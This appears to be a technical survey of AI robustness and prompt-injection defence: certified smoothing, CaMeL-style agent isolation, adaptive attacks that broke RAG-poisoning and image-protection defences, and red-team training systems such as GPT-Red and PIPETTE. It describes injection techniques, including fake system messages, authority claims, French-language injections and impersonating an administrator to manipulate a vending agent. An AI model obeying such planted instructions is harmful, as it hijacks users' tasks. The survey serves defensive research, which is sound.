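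Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. Measure the size $r$ of an attacker's change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance $r$. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the classifier must treat most copies alike. In the worst case, $p$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The label is safe as long as this stays above one half, which gives a certified radius of

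$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The same calculation bounds how well membership inference can work against an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise, because in both cases the noise makes two nearby inputs hard to tell apart.

For example, let colour values run from 0 to 1, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$. Then $R=0.25\times 1.28=0.32$. The label stays the same if an attacker changes one colour value by up to 0.32, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to about 1.5 steps on the usual scale of 255. This holds for every attack, even by someone who has the model's weights. The radius would have to be 1.74 to cover the usual limit of 8 steps for every value.

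The system can't compute $p$ exactly, so it classifies many noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit for $p$. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius is at most about $3.8\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence, even if every copy gets the same label. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. Their classifier was right on 67% of images without an attack, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design.

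A certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but the label may still be wrong. The guarantee covers only changes of limited total size, so it doesn't apply if an attacker crops the picture or knocks over the stop sign. Attacks within the certified radius are a good test of the software, since a success rate above the small error allowed by the confidence limit would reveal a bug. These attacks have to average their gradients over the noise, or obfuscated gradients may make them fail. Attacks outside the radius show how much robustness the defence has beyond what is proved.

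### Agents whose actions untrusted text cannot choose

No one has proved that a language model will ignore planted instructions, because instructions and data reach the model as a single stream of text. Some designers therefore base the guarantee on ordinary code outside the model. This code limits what an agent can do even if the model follows planted instructions.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, and can extract information such as an address, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each tool call against a security policy before making it.

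Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague the file mentioned in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step, such as deleting mail, because the program exists before any model reads the notes. The attacker might still replace the colleague's address. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a suitable policy can block the message or require the user's approval.

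The guarantee is only as good as the policies somebody writes for it, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting them all. CaMeL also doesn't prevent false text in a summary. A planted sentence can make the agent report that a meeting has moved to Friday without any tool call breaking a rule. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

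*Composable Trust for Language Models* similarly separates what code can guarantee from what a model can only be tested for. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it arrives on. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything that combines several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. A monitor that contains no language model chooses the operation from the most trusted instruction and allows an action only if the inputs that control the action rank high enough.

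The number of trust levels is finite, so a program can check every combination. This check proves that untrusted text can't change the chosen operation or authorise an action. Because combining inputs never raises their trust level, the result extends to chains of any length. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so it would hold even if the supplier had trained the model to help attackers.

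Untrusted text can still affect the answer. To reduce this, the model first rewrites each less trusted input as plain facts, leaving out any commands, and a wrapper then labels each input with its trust level. For one open model, these measures raised the share of injections that failed to steer the answer from 27% to 94%, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%. Under adaptive attacks, the share was 87%. These shares were measured in tests, so better attacks could lower them, but the limit on actions would remain.

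The proof holds only if the monitor works, the software carrying out the actions is secure, and every input has the right label. A tester should concentrate on these assumptions. For example, if a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the system gives the email the user's level of trust unless it has a separate channel for pasted text. An attacker who persuades people to paste text could then control the agent without breaking any rule in the proof.

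## Looking for attacks the designers did not anticipate

Most defences have no mathematical guarantee, and their tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to include. Such tests tend to overstate safety, because real attackers soon move on to attacks the tests left out. The same people often build the defence and choose the test attacks, so if they overlook an attack, they neither design for it nor test it. They also adjust the defence until every attack on their list fails, and after that the tests mostly confirm what they have already fixed.

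Even the choice of software for a test can hide a weakness. Glaze is a free program that slightly alters artworks to stop image generators trained on them from copying the artist's style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on protected art with a standard script instead of the one Glaze's designers had used, without trying to get round the protection. People then compared the results with imitations based on unprotected art, and preferred the imitation of protected art in 30% of cases, where 50% would mean that the protection did nothing. The designers' own results implied a rate of at most 10%, because the imitation of protected art can win the comparison only if imitation fails for the unprotected work (4% of works in their test) or succeeds for the protected one (6%).

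### How far an attack departs from the test

Suppose the company with the email assistant has tested injections that present the attacker's task as a step the assistant must finish first. An attacker could depart from that test in three ways:

- *A new wording of a known technique.* The email calls the extra step a "compliance check" where the test emails called it "verification".
- *A new technique within the threat model.* The email gives its instructions in French, or hides them in the first letters of each line. The attacker still controls only the text of one email.
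- *An attack outside the threat model.* The attacker sends a calendar invitation, which the assistant also reads, although the threat model mentions only emails.

A defence that fails against a new wording of a known attack has probably learned surface details of the test attacks. If it fails against a new technique, the test was too narrow. Testing under one threat model cannot find attacks that fall outside it, so somebody also has to question the threat model. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) uses the word "unforeseen" only for attacks of this last kind, where the real attacker can use every input the designer assumed and others as well.

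### One missing question defeats three layers

A small change in the form of an attack defeated a defence for retrieval systems, which find documents relevant to a question and give them to a language model to use in its answer. Anyone who can add documents, such as by editing a wiki, may be able to plant false answers. In the known attack PoisonedRAG, the attacker adds five documents for each target question. Each document repeats the question word for word, which helps the system find it, and then states a wrong answer in fluent prose.

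*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with three layers. The first scores every document for suspicious features and blocks any that score 0.5 or more. The second ranks the retrieved documents by how much the system should trust them. The third asks three language models from different companies the question and, if they disagree, discards the least trusted document and tries once more. In a test with 100 questions and a collection of 2.7 million passages, the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

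Mohanty and colleagues then tested the defence against an attacker who had read its design. This attacker left out the question at the start of each document and added an ordinary title, but kept the false passage unchanged. The first layer blocked none of the 500 documents. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions with the defence and 56% without it. On a second collection, it succeeded on 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

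The researchers traced what each layer had done and found that nearly all the original protection came from one check, which looked for a word-for-word copy of the question. A match gave a document a score of exactly 0.5, just enough to block it. Without that check, the other two layers did not help, because they judge a document partly by whether it agrees with the others. Once the planted documents outnumber the honest ones, an honest document looks like an outlier, and the third layer may discard it. The three models then agree because they all receive the same false evidence. In the most heavily poisoned tests, their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale up to 1, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

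The change lowered the attack's success rate against the undefended system from 79% to 56%, presumably because documents that repeat the question are easier to retrieve. But it raised the success rate against the defended system from 1% to 62%, so an attacker facing this defence would still make the change.

### A technique the search passed over

An adaptive search can also miss a technique that its threat model allows. *AutoPI* cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, planting text that imitates a new turn of the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The less restricted attacker had used its attempts on other techniques. A report based on that attacker alone would have put the risk at 40%, although the single technique succeeded in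 64% of scenarios.

Some effective techniques are simple. In *AutoPI*'s tests, a travel-booking agent ignored the benchmark's standard injection but followed one written entirely in French. None of the three rival attack programs in the comparison succeeded by switching language.

### Image classifiers facing a different kind of change

Adversarial training usually protects an image classifier against small changes to each colour value. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined whether this protection extends to other changes. They trained 48 classifiers on eight kinds of attack and tested each one on all eight. For classifiers trained on the usual attack, six kinds served as unforeseen attacks. Three add artificial fog, snow or a striped texture, one warps the image, one alters its compressed form, and one limits only the sum of all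 the changes.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers did not compare raw accuracies. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$, a classifier's score is

$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Best}(A,\epsilon_k)},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is its accuracy under the attack and $\mathrm{Best}$ is the highest accuracy they could reach by training against that same attack. A score near 100 means that the classifier does about as well as one built for the purpose. The table shows what happened as they allowed larger changes during training.

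| Largest change per colour value in training (out of 255) | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7 | 14 | 87% |
| 1 | 46 | 31 | 86% |
| 4 | 72 | 42 | 84% |
| 8 | 83 | 42 | 80% |
| 16 | 89 | 38 | 75% |
| 32 | 88 | 32 | 71% |

Both scores rise up to a limit of 4. After that, the score on the familiar attack keeps rising to 89, while the average on the other attacks falls. A designer who tested only the familiar attack would choose the classifier in the fifth row, which is worse against the other attacks and less accurate on ordinary images.

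Training against a limit on the overall size of the change worked better, with a best average of 50.7. Training against both limits at once took twice as much computing and reached 50.9, so adding a second, similar attack hardly helped. Mixing random distortions into the training images, instead of using attacks, modestly raised an ordinary network's average from 13 to 23 without lowering its accuracy.

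Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) partly explain these results in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They proved that, apart from sampling error, a classifier's losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the average distances each attack can move the classifier's scores. Training that keeps the scores steady under a known attack may therefore help against an unknown one. In their experiments, it improved robustness to an attack that shifts parts of the image sideways. However, the limit doesn't guarantee robustness to an unknown attack, because nobody can measure in advance how far that attack can move the scores.

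Dai and colleagues also suggest that a designer set two standards for a deployed classifier, a looser one for a short period after someone discovers a new attack and a stricter one once the designer has had time to update the classifier. This makes sense for any defence that its owner can still change.

### Protected pictures that nobody can update

Some people try to protect themselves from facial recognition by altering their photographs before posting them. Fawkes, a program with more than 500,000 downloads by 2021, makes almost invisible changes to photographs of a face. If a company trains a facial-recognition system on the altered photographs, the system should learn misleading features and later fail to recognise the person in unaltered ones. The attacker here is the company, and it acts after the owner no longer controls the picture.

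*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey. The tools raised one standard system's error rate for protected people from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then acted as a company that wants to defeat the tools. Because both tools are public, the researchers could run them on other people's photographs and train the system to treat the altered and original versions alike. The error rate for protected people fell to that of everyone else. A company can run the tools as often as it likes, but the people using them can't check whether they are safe because they never see the company's system.

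The company could also wait for a newer model. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a facial-recognition model published in March 2021 was already immune to it, although nobody had designed the model with Fawkes in mind. An updated Fawkes in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on the model it targeted but failed against the March model. The update did not protect earlier users either. When half of a person's photographs had the old protection and half the new, the targeted model's error rate was only 6%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because a protected photograph has to withstand every future method, and they argue for laws instead.

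Tools that protect artists' work from imitation have the same problem, and *Glaze* (2023), which introduced the program of that name, acknowledges that it is hard to make such a system future-proof. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. Their best method added random noise to the protected pictures and then ran them through a standard program for enlarging images. For each of the three tools, people preferred the resulting imitations to those based on unprotected art in more than 40% of comparisons for the median artist. Glaze's designers had tested a close variant, which compressed the image instead of adding noise, and found that their protection held. After learning of the results from Hönig and colleagues, the designers released a version that resists these attacks, but it does not help pictures already online.

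*Nightshade* (2023) describes a more aggressive tool, which alters images so that a generator trained on them learns wrong associations. This is meant to deter companies from ignoring an artist's refusal. The tool's designers argue that detection would not defeat this purpose, because a company that recognised the altered images would have to leave them out of its training data, as the artist wanted. This argument holds only if nobody can remove the alteration.

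*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any unaltered ones. According to the University of Cambridge, the program learns what the alterations look like from publicly available examples, then removes them and restores the picture, so a company can train on it after all.

By 2026, attackers no longer needed a specialised program like LightShed. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose image models to clean up protected pictures, which weakened or removed six protections. In a study with 15 participants, LightShed did badly against Mist, one of the artists' tools. In over 85% of image pairs, participants preferred the image based on an unprotected picture to the one based on a picture LightShed had cleaned. When one of OpenAI's image models did the cleaning, participants usually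 thought the results matched the intended subject better than images based on unprotected pictures. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build a protection that would resist this attack by running an image model at every step of computing the alteration. It survived on only 17% of a small set of test images. An invisible watermark called VINE looked more promising against the image models, but cropping away 0.7% of the picture destroyed it.

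The strongest of these image models came out after 2023, so no list of attacks from that year could have included them. Their developers were not trying to build attacks. A designer can still estimate how quickly protection will fade by designing it against models from several years ago and testing it on later ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for ordinary image classifiers, starting with the best models of 2015. Altered images that fooled classifiers of that period had almost no effect on recent ones.

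### Holding out whole families

When a defence learns from examples of attacks, testers often hold back a random fifth of the examples for the test and train the defence on the rest. If the collection contains ten techniques, that fifth will usually contain all ten, so the test measures resistance to new wordings of known techniques, but not to new techniques.

To measure resistance to new techniques, the testers have to keep every example of a technique out of the training data. In this invented example, a company has attacks from five families and trains a filter to catch them. For the last column, it trains five filters, each on four of the families, and tests each filter on the family left out of its training.

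| Family | Attacks that get through, random examples held out | Attacks that get through, whole family held out |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of authority | 3% | 9% |
| Fake system messages | 2% | 35% |
| Encoded text | 4% | 80% |
| Role-play | 3% | 22% |
| Another language | 3% | 61% |
| Average | 3% | 41% |

The filter the company deploys should be trained on all five families, so its success against them will be close to the middle column. The last column is a better guide to how the filter would perform against a sixth. Its result on the family it handles worst matters as well as the average, since an attacker can choose which family to use.

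A family of attacks is no longer unseen once the designer has looked at the result and fixed the weakness. Kang and colleagues therefore advise designers never to train on their six attacks. A company can follow the same rule by giving one or two families to someone outside the design team, who keeps them secret until the final test. The families also have to be distinct. If "fake system messages" and "fake error messages" count as two families, training the filter on one will help it catch the other, and the test will overstate how well it handles unseen attacks.

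### Counting techniques as well as successes

A red team needs a list of attack families to hold some out, and it can also use the list to track which techniques it has tried. *AutoPI* (November 2026) uses a published catalogue that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes, such as faking the source of the text or giving false reasons to comply, divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A language model writes an injection for each sub-technique. If an injection fails, the model can diagnose the failure and write another version of the same idea. *Coverage* is the share of techniques that succeeded at least once.

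The table compares two versions of *AutoPI* with two rival attackers on AgentDojo. All four attacked an agent running the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Success rates are per scenario, and each attacker had the same amount of computing unless its run ended early.

| Attacker | Success rate | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| CtH (trained by reinforcement learning) | 84% | 21 |
| *AutoPI*, refining one good injection | 68% | 20 |
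| PIMiner (uses a library of strategies) | 57% | 22 |
| *AutoPI*, trying every sub-technique | 43% | 31 |

CtH breaks almost twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but does so in fewer ways. More than 99% of its successful injections include a claim of authority. A company that wants to know whether the agent is safe should look at the 84%. One that wants to know what to fix needs the sweep as well, because blocking false claims of authority could leave many other techniques working. (Attacks that lack variety also make poor training data.)

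Defences can also rank differently by attack success rate than by coverage. *AutoPI* cites a study called ASPIRE in which PIGuard lowered the success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities than PIGuard (18.8% compared with 12.5%). None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

*AutoPI* writes its attacks from the same catalogue used to measure them, which could bias the comparison in its favour. To guard against this, the researchers labelled every attacker's successes by the same procedure, without looking at what the attacker had intended, and compared equal numbers of successes. *AutoPI*'s sweep still led, with about 23 techniques to PIMiner's 20. The researchers also measured how different the attack texts were, which doesn't require the catalogue. By that measure, the sweep led on scenarios that the benchmark's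 standard injection could not break, but PIMiner equalled or beat it when all scenarios were counted.

Coverage is harder to interpret when a model is robust. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the full sweep broke only 6 of 97 scenarios, and six successes can't show much variety. Testers should report which techniques they tried as well as which ones worked, so that readers can tell a technique that failed from one that nobody tried. Even complete coverage of a catalogue leaves out techniques that nobody has described yet.

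### Bringing in people who did not build the defence

Designers usually rely on outsiders to find attacks they don't know about themselves. According to *AutoPI*, the benchmarks researchers normally use for agent defences cover only two to four of the catalogue's six classes of attack. People attacking a live defence used faked structure, disguised text and social pressure much more than the collections of known attacks would suggest.

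The company should tell outsiders how the defence works, for the reasons Kerckhoffs gave, but they may search more widely if they don't see the list of attacks it has already tried. It also helps to accept findings that break the rules of the threat model and record them separately, since the calendar invitation would otherwise go unreported. A team that earns a fee for every success will repeat whatever works, so the company should pay more for new techniques. Google reportedly does something similar with its automated red team, rewarding it for new ways of manipulating the model rather than new wordings.

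The testers also need to be free to find that the defence fails. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to judge their imitations, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in tools meant to protect them. A design team with a release date may also be reluctant to expose weaknesses in its own defence.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

After a while, a red team finds the same techniques again and again, and somebody has to decide whether to continue. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next successful attack will use a technique the team has not yet seen. The testers sort their $n$ successful attacks by technique and count the techniques that occur exactly once, $f_1$. The estimate is

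$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 12 of 200 successful attacks (6%) each use a technique that no other attack in the set uses, then about 6% of further successful attacks from the same source should use a new technique.

Suppose we remove one of the 200 attacks at random and check whether any of the other 199 uses the same technique. For 12 of the 200 attacks, none does, so the probability that the removed attack's technique is absent from the rest is exactly 6%. The next attack will be compared with 200 attacks instead of 199, so the probability that its technique is new should be close to 6%.

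At a rate of 6%, the chance that at least one of the next 50 successful attacks uses a new technique is $1-0.94^{50}$, or about 95%, if the attacks are independent. The 6% estimate is uncertain. If another eight techniques occur exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1% to 11%. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort the attacks. If they use 132 sub-techniques instead of 34 techniques, more categories will occur only once, and the estimate will rise.

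The attacks must also be independent, which they often aren't. If one tester finds a technique and submits 40 versions of it, $n$ grows by 40 and $f_1$ does not grow, so the estimate falls although nobody has learned anything about other techniques. Counting each technique once per tester reduces this problem.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate applies only to the source of the 200 attacks. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an attack from the red team uses technique $i$, and $q_i$ the same probability for a real attacker. After $n$ attacks by the red team, the chance that the real attacker's next attack uses a technique the team has not seen is on average

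$$\sum_i q_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

If the two sources are alike, this sum shrinks as the team keeps testing. But if the team never uses a technique, $p_i=0$ and the factor $(1-p_i)^n$ stays at 1 however long the team tests. Suppose nobody on the team would think of writing in French, and 30% of a real attacker's injections are in French. The team's estimate could fall to zero while at least 30% of that attacker's injections would still be new to the team.

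This would have happened with TriShieldRAG. All 500 original documents used the same technique, so no technique occurred exactly once and the estimate would have been 0%. The first attacker who had read the design did something different every time. Real attacks usually come from a different source than the test attacks, because real attackers speak other languages, have other goals, use tools released after the test, and face a defence that already blocks what the red team found.

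Comparing two independent teams gives some idea of how large this difference can be. The successful attacks from *AutoPI*'s full sweep used 31 techniques, and its three rivals together missed six of them, or 19%. The rivals also found three that the sweep missed. A company can make the same comparison by having a second team start from scratch and counting how many of its techniques the first team had already found. If the overlap is small, the first team's Good-Turing estimate is a poor guide to what outsiders will do, however low it is.

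## Using the attacks found to improve the defence

A developer can also train the model on the attacks that a red team finds. Whether the model then resists new attacks depends largely on how varied the training attacks are and whether they change as the model learns.

### Training against attacks that keep changing

The method comes from image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a minimum over models of a maximum over attacks:

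$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image with the correct label $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes $\delta$ the attacker may make. The maximum represents the attack, a search for the change that raises the loss $L$ most for a given model. The minimum represents training, a search for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change.

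For each batch of images, the training program runs a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

PGD may miss the change to an image that raises the classifier's loss the most. To check, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. For each image, the searches ended at similar losses with no outliers, so a gradient search probably couldn't easily find a much worse change. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46% accuracy under attack.

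Training on a fixed stock of attacks solves an easier problem. Suppose the developer attacks the original model once and saves the change $\delta_0$ found for each image. Training then lowers the loss on those saved changes, but

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

so the left side can fall almost to zero while the right side stays high. The saved changes were chosen to defeat the old weights, and the new weights may have different weaknesses.

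The same happens with language models, where a second model usually writes the attacks. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and measured the injection success rate per test case.

| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Against fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Against an attacker that also learns | 4.4% | 25.8% |
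| The same, then imitation of safe examples | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training the agent on fixed templates cut the success rate of fixed attacks by 62%, but cut the rate for adaptive attacks by only 25%. Training it against an attacker that learned alongside it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by another five points. Each side also trained against earlier versions of the other, partly so that the agent would still resist old attacks.

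The largest drop came from the final step. Stronger models carried out tasks while the trained attackers planted injections, and the agent learned to imitate the runs that those models finished safely. The adaptive attacker in this test revised its injections during each task, but its weights were the same for every defence. An attacker trained against the final agent might do better than 0.2%.

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can also learn what attacks look like without learning what they do. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand. They kept each attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the target tool, but presented the goal as part of a plausible workflow, so that the agent took several normal steps before doing harm. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against MetaSecAlign, one of the defences trained on known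 attacks that adaptive attacks later broke, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a separate guard model.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained attackers and defenders together on a much larger scale. GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, is a version of GPT-5.5 trained to attack other models. The training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues used *self-play*, in which the attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. Each round has five steps:

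1. A program picks a task, a defender, a goal such as stealing a password, and one thing the attacker may edit, such as an email or a web page.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules of the threat model.
4. The defender carries out the task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task. Both then update their weights.

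In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced several defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one first. Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against attackers that did not learn, and these defenders improved more slowly and ended up less robust than those trained by self-play. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) had found a similar advantage for chat models, where training both sides together improved safety by 17.33% over training against a static attacker.

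Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. The human figure is probably an average over individual attacks rather than the share of scenarios that hundreds of contestants broke between them. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead comes from repeated attempts.

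GPT-Red also attacked a live system, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office by talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. To do this, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator. An ordinary customer would not have had such a good simulation, but the test showed that attacks prepared in a laboratory can work on a product in use. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and by July new safeguards were being tested.

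OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training, as it had done with earlier attackers for several previous models. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release, and only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections worked against GPT-5.6. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, so it is closer to a jailbreak. One type of direct attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but its success rate later fell below 10%.

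The 0.05% figure comes from tests with the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use and still be weak against an attacker that uses other kinds. The held-out tests that Wallace and colleagues report partly address this.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | New to the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Environments | 0.05% of attempts |
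| GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Scenarios | Under 4% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's strongest saved attacks, and datasets left out of training | Attacks, or whole kinds of task | 11% to just under 50% |
| Contestants' saved attacks | Attacks and attackers | None |

For the third row, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out a dataset from each kind of task, and all software tasks done by agents. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but the model is still much less robust against these attacks than the 0.05% suggests.

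Only the last test uses attacks that GPT-Red did not write. People wrote those attacks for older models and could not revise them against GPT-5.6. A stronger test would use a separately trained attacker that could query GPT-5.6 and adapt to it.

### More broken tasks, weaker defence

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. PIPETTE, the purple-teaming study by He and colleagues, examines how this repetition affects a defence.

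The researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, two existing tools that train an attacking model, on 560 tasks with Qwen3-4B as the target. They used each tool's successful attacks to train a separate copy of the target, then attacked the copies with three methods absent from training. In the table, a task counts as broken if any attack on it succeeded. The last two columns give the share of 40 test cases in which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the agent.

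| Source of the training attacks | Training tasks broken | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 70.54% | 20.0% | 2.5% |

In reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. When trained by imitation, it copied the actions that the original agent took when nobody attacked it. PISmith broke twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer and supplied 7,132 attacks, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

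He et al. think both tools kept reusing a few tricks. An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by looking for a second trick once it has found one that works. Suppose a thousand training attacks all contain the claim that the user's task is already finished. The agent may learn to ignore this claim from the first few dozen. The rest would then add little, and none would prepare it for an injection disguised as an item on a to-do list.

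Both older tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by the wording. An attacker can satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, as RL-Hammer's designers had already noticed. PIPETTE instead rewards new techniques:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 recurring components, so that it can represent each description as a combination of a few of them. These components form a dictionary of known techniques.
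3. For each new attack, a second language model grades how fully the closest known techniques explain it. The result is a score $E$ between 0 and 1.
4. The attacker earns an extra reward of

$$r=s\,(1-E),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

A successful attack earns an extra reward of 0.1 if known techniques explain 90% of it, and 0.8 if they explain only 20%. Failed attacks earn no extra reward, so the attacker can't earn it through novelty alone. The program rebuilds the dictionary of known techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the older ones in it, which stops the attacker from earning the reward again by reusing them.

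PIPETTE broke the most training tasks and produced the most robust agents, so a developer doesn't have to choose between successful attacks and varied ones. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) likewise found that training against a larger, more capable attacker made a defender more robust. A stronger attacker may help as long as it doesn't use its extra ability to repeat one kind of attack.

The evidence is limited because the test had only 40 cases. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 hijacked cases against 11, and two equally robust agents would differ that much by chance about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared when He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by either method, but the differences were only one and two cases. When they trained Qwen3-4B by imitation, PISmith's attacks gave the better defence by one case.

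The 40 cases were also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose them from those in which static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The figures therefore do not estimate how often an attack would succeed on ordinary tasks. Nobody has checked the novelty-grading model against human judgement, and the three sets of attacks differed in size as well as variety. He and colleagues do not say that lack of variety fully explains the result, though it is a plausible explanation. The study is at least a good reason to measure the trained defence directly instead of inferring its quality from the red team's score.

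PIPETTE is also meant to keep the agent useful. A single reward for the whole task doesn't show which words caused a failure, so the agent may learn to stop whenever it reads something suspicious. Because the researchers know the exact injection during training, they can compare how likely each word of the agent's output would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection and if it had been told to obey it. Words that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it get a higher reward. With this addition and a reward for checking each planned action against the user's request, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of tasks without an attack, compared with 60% after plain reinforcement learning and 62% before any training.

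PIPETTE collects all its attacks from the undefended model and then trains the defence once, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent. GPT-Red and *CoER* can find these weaknesses because their defenders change during the attack training.

### Defences that keep learning after release

A defence trained only before release stays fixed while attackers continue to learn. One response is to keep finding attacks and improving the defence after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red-teaming that looks for new attacks on a browser agent so that the company can patch the weaknesses before outsiders exploit them.

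*Self-Evolving Defense*, from September 2026, proposes a system that updates itself without retraining. After each task, a judge model reads the record of what the agent did. If the agent did harm, the system turns the failure into a general rule covering what to look for and how to respond. It groups related rules under broader ones. Before each new task, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

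X-Teaming, a jailbreak attack that adapts over repeated attempts, succeeded on 50% of forbidden requests to the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The system lowered this rate to 7.8%, while the best of four other defences lowered it to 35.2%. Recalling past attacks alone reduced the rate to 19.7%. Turning those attacks into rules reduced it to 14.0%, and grouping the rules reduced it to 7.8%.

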